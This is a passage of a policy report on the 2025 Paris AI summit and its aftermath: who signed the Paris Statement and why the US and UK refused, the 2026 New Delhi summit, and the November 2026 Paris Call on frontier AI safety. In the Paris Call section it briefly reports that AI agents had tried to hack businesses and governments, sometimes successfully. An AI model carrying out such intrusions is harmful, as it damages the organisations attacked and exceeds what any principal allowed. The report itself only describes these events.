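The promises continued to have an effect after the deadline. Bengio and colleagues found that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated such frameworks and a few jurisdictions began to turn some of these practices into law.

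### Safety events around the summit

There were plenty of opportunities to discuss safety, mostly away from the Grand Palais. The largest gathering was the first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), held at the OECD's Paris headquarters on 6 and 7 February. The OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Maria Ressa among the speakers. The conference ended with a ten-point call to action for policymakers, researchers and companies, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

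Its programme was broader than the word "safety" might suggest. Knott's *Paris AI Summit summary* describes a talk by the researcher Kate Crawford on AI's environmental impact. She warned that more efficient models may lead people to use AI more, just as better roads bring more traffic, and she wanted regulators to demand a full account of companies' energy sources and emissions.

On 7 February the OECD also launched a reporting framework for the G7's code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. *Shaping the Future of AI Governance* describes the official side events on standards and risk management that the OECD hosted on 11 February, while leaders met at the Grand Palais. The IASEAI conference returned to Paris in 2026 with more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm* (2026).

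### The case against the summit

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement the company published. He predicted that AI systems would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people, possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. He wanted governments to require companies to be open about their safety plans and to help measure the risks of cyberattacks, weapons and AI acting on its own. Amodei had a commercial interest in this requirement, since Anthropic already had a safety plan and the requirement would bind its rivals too. He also wanted democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which is hard to combine with a joint safety effort that includes China.

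Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, called the Paris Statement a step backwards for international cooperation. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that his institute urged countries not to sign it. *'Devoid of any meaning'* (Davies, 2025) reports that Tegmark also blamed the text's weakness for the refusals to sign. This may partly explain Britain's refusal, but it is a poor explanation for that of the United States, whose vice president had complained in Paris about too much regulation.

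Critics of the summit argue that the risks were growing and that France diluted the narrow mandate earlier summits had to deal with them. The second edition of the safety report supports the claim about growing risks, at least for cyberattacks and biological weapons. The mandate was less narrow than this argument suggests, because the Bletchley Declaration also mentioned human rights, fairness and privacy. The complaint about dilution is strongest on follow-up, since the first edition of the report and the companies' frameworks were both due in Paris and the summit made little use of either.

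Other critics accepted much of the wider agenda but objected that France had done too little with it. David Leslie of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, told Davies that the statement did not deal adequately with real-world harms. He also wanted more discussion of smaller countries' access to computing power and their terms of trade with large technology companies. Jessica Galissaire of Renaissance Numérique thought that "sustainable" and "inclusive" meant nothing without agreed definitions, though she welcomed the plan for an energy observatory.

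### The organisers' reply and the two tests

The organisers argued that people's trust in AI also depends on what it does to their work, whether they can believe what they read, who controls the technology and who can use it. They added that countries outside the existing initiatives needed a voice. The International AI Safety Report supports the substance of their argument, because its first edition treated jobs, market concentration and unequal access as risks in their own right.

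*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio co-authored, argued that a wide agenda still has drawbacks. It was written before the Paris summit, so its concerns are predictions. It held that no other forum was devoted specifically to the most capable AI systems. It considered the French model a useful way to bring in more countries and subjects, but warned that the model could move attention away from the few developers of advanced AI and draw the summits into wider disputes, such as those over social media.

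They proposed splitting the summits in two. Leading AI countries and companies would handle the governance of advanced AI, and a larger group would discuss public benefits, with an agenda set by the host. Criteria for joining the first group could include a country's AI capabilities, the companies under its jurisdiction and its concentration of experts.

That would leave most countries out of the talks on the gravest risks. Okolo and Raji (2026) object to something similar in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*. They use "Global Majority" to mean countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania that have been socially and economically marginalised. They see a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries in international AI governance, and argue that inclusion has to mean helping to create agreements rather than signing ones that others have drafted.

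The Paris summit met this standard only in part. India helped run it, but most of the 100 or more countries with participants there had no seat in the governance group.

However, a body with a narrow subject can still have a broad membership. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Indonesia and the Philippines all nominated members of the safety report's panel, and Okolo was one of the report's writers. The panel could only advise, which falls short of the leadership that Okolo and Raji want. But it gave these countries a part in the discussion of advanced AI, which a membership rule based on capability would deny them.

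The scientific work has since split in a similar way. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the report's second edition partly to complement a new UN scientific panel with a broader remit. The United Nations released that panel's preliminary report shortly before its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026.

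## The joint statement, the countries that refused it and the handover to India

The Paris Statement of 11 February 2025 is the best record of what governments at the summit could agree on. It is short, at 799 words according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), and it places no binding duty on anyone. In the version that the Prime Minister of Canada published, the signatories affirm six priorities:

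- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- good conditions for innovation, without market concentration
- uses of AI that benefit work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- better coordination of international governance

Few governments would object to any of these aims. The signatories did not rank them or explain how to settle conflicts between them, so a country that wants faster adoption and one that wants stricter rules can both find support in the list.

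The signatories also welcomed the energy observatory, the network of observatories on AI and work, and the public interest platform that became Current AI, but the wording commits them to little. For example, the statement attributes the platform's launch to "founding members", so a country could sign without joining the platform or paying for it.

The signatories renewed a promise to start a UN scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. Both now exist, but the Paris Statement deserves little credit for them because UN members had already agreed to create them in the Global Digital Compact, five months before the summit.

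The statement deals with civil uses of AI, although the text Canada published has no clause limiting it to them. It lists international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) among the subjects for global reflection but contains nothing on weapons. France handled defence separately, and a smaller group of countries signed another declaration that week on human control of AI-enabled weapons.

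### How the wording on risk changed after Bletchley Park

In about 70 words on trust and safety, the signatories commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments that came out of them, and promised to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity". This is the statement's only use of the word "risks", and it refers to false or misleading content, not to weapons, cyberattacks or a loss of control.

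The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was also non-binding, but it was much more specific than the Paris Statement. It warned of potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It expressed particular concern about cybersecurity, biotechnology and "unintended issues of control", meaning AI systems that do not do what people want. It also gave developers of advanced AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and the Paris Statement contains nothing comparable.

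The signatories noted the earlier commitments, which is weaker than renewing them, and did not mention that the companies' deadline for publishing safety frameworks fell at this summit. France and India could reply that the earlier declaration still stood and that governments did not need to repeat it every 15 months. The praise for Bletchley Park supports that reading.

### Who signed

Canada's list names 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60 signatories. Some accounts, including the Taipei Times column, mistakenly report 60 countries. Others give higher totals because governments could add their names later.

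All 27 EU member states signed, making up nearly half of the countries on the list. India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and seven African countries also signed. China's signature attracted attention because the United States had refused to sign, but China had already signed the Bletchley Declaration, and nothing in the Paris text would constrain it.

Britain was the other prominent country that did not sign. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that several other countries from the Bletchley process also refused. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley Park, six are missing from Canada's list: the United States, Britain, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the Philippines and Turkey. The United States and Britain refused publicly. The other four may also have refused, or their governments may have been slow to decide or had nobody in Paris with the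 authority to sign.

### The American refusal

JD Vance, the American vice president, told the plenary that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not AI safety. He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. He suggested that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would protect the public or only the company's position. He wanted AI to be free of ideological bias, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments, whose cheap technology could give them a hold over a country's information systems.

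Vance also complained about foreign governments that "tighten screws" on American technology companies. According to the University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, he was probably referring to the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, two laws on online platforms.

The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign. RUSI mentions wide speculation that the language on diversity and inclusion was partly responsible, and the Oxford comment suggests that some people may have seen "ideological bias" in the call for inclusive AI and respect for international frameworks. This explanation is an inference, but it fits the text better than Vance's argument about regulation. The Paris Statement regulates nothing, but it repeatedly uses the word "inclusive" and endorses gender equality, the UN's development goals and a UN dialogue on governance, none of which was a priority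 for the Trump administration.

### The British refusal

The British government said it refused to sign because the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security".

Both descriptions are accurate. The signatories noted discussions of governance elsewhere and asked for existing efforts to fit together, but did not settle which body should do what. National security, cyberattacks and biological weapons do not appear in the text.

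These reasons do not fully explain why Britain refused to sign, since it could have signed and said that it wanted more. The Bletchley Declaration, from Britain's own summit, also had little detail on how countries should govern AI together, and signing another vague text would have done Britain little harm. Some observers suspected that Britain wanted to stay close to Washington, but the prime minister's spokesman said he was not aware of the American reasons. Britain's concern about security seems to have been genuine, since it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after the summit. It was not boycotting the event either, since it signed separate agreements there on sustainability and cybersecurity.

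### How other governments responded

European leaders mostly responded to Vance. Macron argued that people needed rules in order to trust AI, but also promised to simplify Europe's. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, similarly said that AI had to be safe and have people's confidence, and that the EU would cut red tape. They were closer to Vance than the argument over the statement suggests, because both sides wanted lighter rules, although they disagreed about how many should remain. China's vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, offered to work with other countries on AI security and to share the technology's benefits.

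### What Modi asked for

Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister, co-chaired the plenary with Macron and offered at its close to host the next summit. The Paris Statement lists four future events at which countries could follow up on their promises, including a summit in Kigali, but doesn't mention the summit in India. The negotiators may have settled the text before India's offer became public.

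In his speech, Modi asked for a collective effort on governance and standards that would address risks and build trust. He said governance also had to promote innovation and give everyone access to AI, especially in the Global South (the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America), where computing power, skilled people, data and money were scarcest. He wanted open-source systems, datasets free of bias, and retraining for workers whose jobs AI would change. Modi treated managing risk and widening access as joint aims of governance, whereas Vance had presented safety rules mainly as a threat to opportunity.

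### The New Delhi summit

India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 21 February 2026, the first summit in the series to take place in the Global South. It set up seven working groups, most of which roughly overlapped with the five Paris tracks.

| Paris track, 2025 | Closest New Delhi group, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public interest AI | Democratising AI resources |
| Future of work | Human capital |
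| Innovation and culture | Resilience, innovation and efficiency |
| Trust in AI | Safe and trusted AI |
| Global governance of AI | None |
| None | Science |
| None | Inclusion for social empowerment |
| None | Economic growth and social good |

India kept the broad French agenda, with safety as one subject among several. Its summit had no group for global governance or culture, even though India had co-chaired the contact group on global governance for Paris. It added science and put more weight on economic and social development.

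The New Delhi summit was also more of a trade fair. It had more than 300 exhibitors from 30 countries, and the organisers added a day because so many people wanted to attend. Delegations came from over 100 countries and included more than 20 heads of state and 60 ministers. Microsoft announced that it expected to spend $50 billion by 2030 on spreading AI in poorer countries. A critic in the online magazine TechPolicy.Press objected that company heads had a round table and a place at the leaders' plenary, while unions and human rights campaigners had no equivalent. The CGT had made a similar complaint about the preparations for Paris.

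More than 80 countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, well above the number that signed in Paris. They included China, as well as the United States and Britain, which had both refused to sign the Paris Statement. Like that statement, the declaration was not binding. Its signatories backed voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI and a charter on spreading access to AI resources.

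The United States probably signed India's declaration because the text contained less for it to object to, not because it had changed its mind. The day before India published the declaration, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

A government can sign a joint statement that requires nothing new without changing what it does, so its signature is mainly evidence of which wording it can accept and which other governments it is willing to appear beside. Vaguer texts are also easier to sign, which makes the number of signatories a weak basis for comparing Paris with New Delhi.

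Switzerland is to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, and the United Arab Emirates the one after that in 2028.

### The Paris Call of November 2026

France returned to the subject of safety on 9 November 2026, when Macron brought together about 50 heads of government, company leaders and researchers at the Élysée Palace and by video. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic took part. The meeting produced a declaration, which the French presidency published as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Government of the Netherlands published as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

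Nichols (2026) explained in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that, since the summit, AI agents had tried to hack into businesses and governments, sometimes successfully.

The declaration covers "frontier" models, the most advanced general-purpose AI. Governments, researchers and developers promised to build a common framework for testing these models and managing their risks. It is to focus on cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Paris Statement had mentioned none of these. The signatories also agreed to publish their evaluation findings, except sensitive ones, in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

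Developers accepted the most concrete duties. They committed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to have a way of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Other commitments are weaker, with developers agreeing to support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and only to "acknowledge" the risk that someone will remove a model's safeguards.

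The last group of promises concerns warnings. The signatories want to share information quickly about serious cyber incidents and failures of control. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, but the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for international cooperation would help.

### Who signed the call, and CeSIA's objection

The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also names four civil society groups, including Bengio's LawZero, and ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs.

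The Dutch list, published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI and the civil society groups. Canada's page notes that the declaration was still open to new endorsements, which could explain the added states but not the absence of Sakana AI. The evidence that Britain signed comes from the Dutch list. *PM call with President Macron of France* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) confirms that the British prime minister joined the discussion but does not mention him signing anything.

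*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the United States, China, Google and Meta among the absentees, although Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting. It does not name India among either the governments that signed or those that were absent. The call has far fewer signatories than the Paris Statement and lacks the two leading AI powers, but several companies that build the most capable models signed it.

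The French AI safety group CeSIA objected that the call "lacks teeth", in Stanciuc's summary. The text supports the objection, since it sets no shared limit on risk, no deadline and no penalty. Nichols noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce it. In Seoul, each company had at least promised to define a level of risk it would not accept. The Paris signatories cited those commitments as groundwork but did not turn them into a common threshold.

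The call makes some conduct easier to check. Outsiders can see whether a company discloses its models' risks, and an independent evaluator with enough access could test a shutdown mechanism. Mistral AI signed in Seoul but then missed the deadline for publishing a safety framework, so what it publishes now will be better evidence of its commitment than its second signature.

### France's priorities since 2025

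On 21 September 2026, seven weeks before the Paris Call, the office of Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, issued a call for human control of the most advanced AI. The leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain and Canada, backed it. They wanted safety tests before release and independent evaluations, and they proposed to examine an international system of oversight. This is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris Call cited. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that France was not among the signatories at the launch. As Le Monde Informatique pointed out, France's absence did not necessarily mean that it disagreed, and it may have preferred to lead its own initiative.

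On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council, his national security meeting with ministers and military chiefs, to AI. But Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace*, noted that companies' security obligations still depended on a cybersecurity bill that the full Assemblée nationale had not yet debated, nearly two years after the EU's deadline.

France has added these risks to its agenda while keeping its economic aims from 2025. On 2 December 2026, less than a month after the Paris Call, the French presidency published *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026) and announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European research into "sovereign" AI, meaning AI that Europe can develop and control itself. Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026), published the next day, stated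 in its headline that another agreement was meant to "win the AI race".
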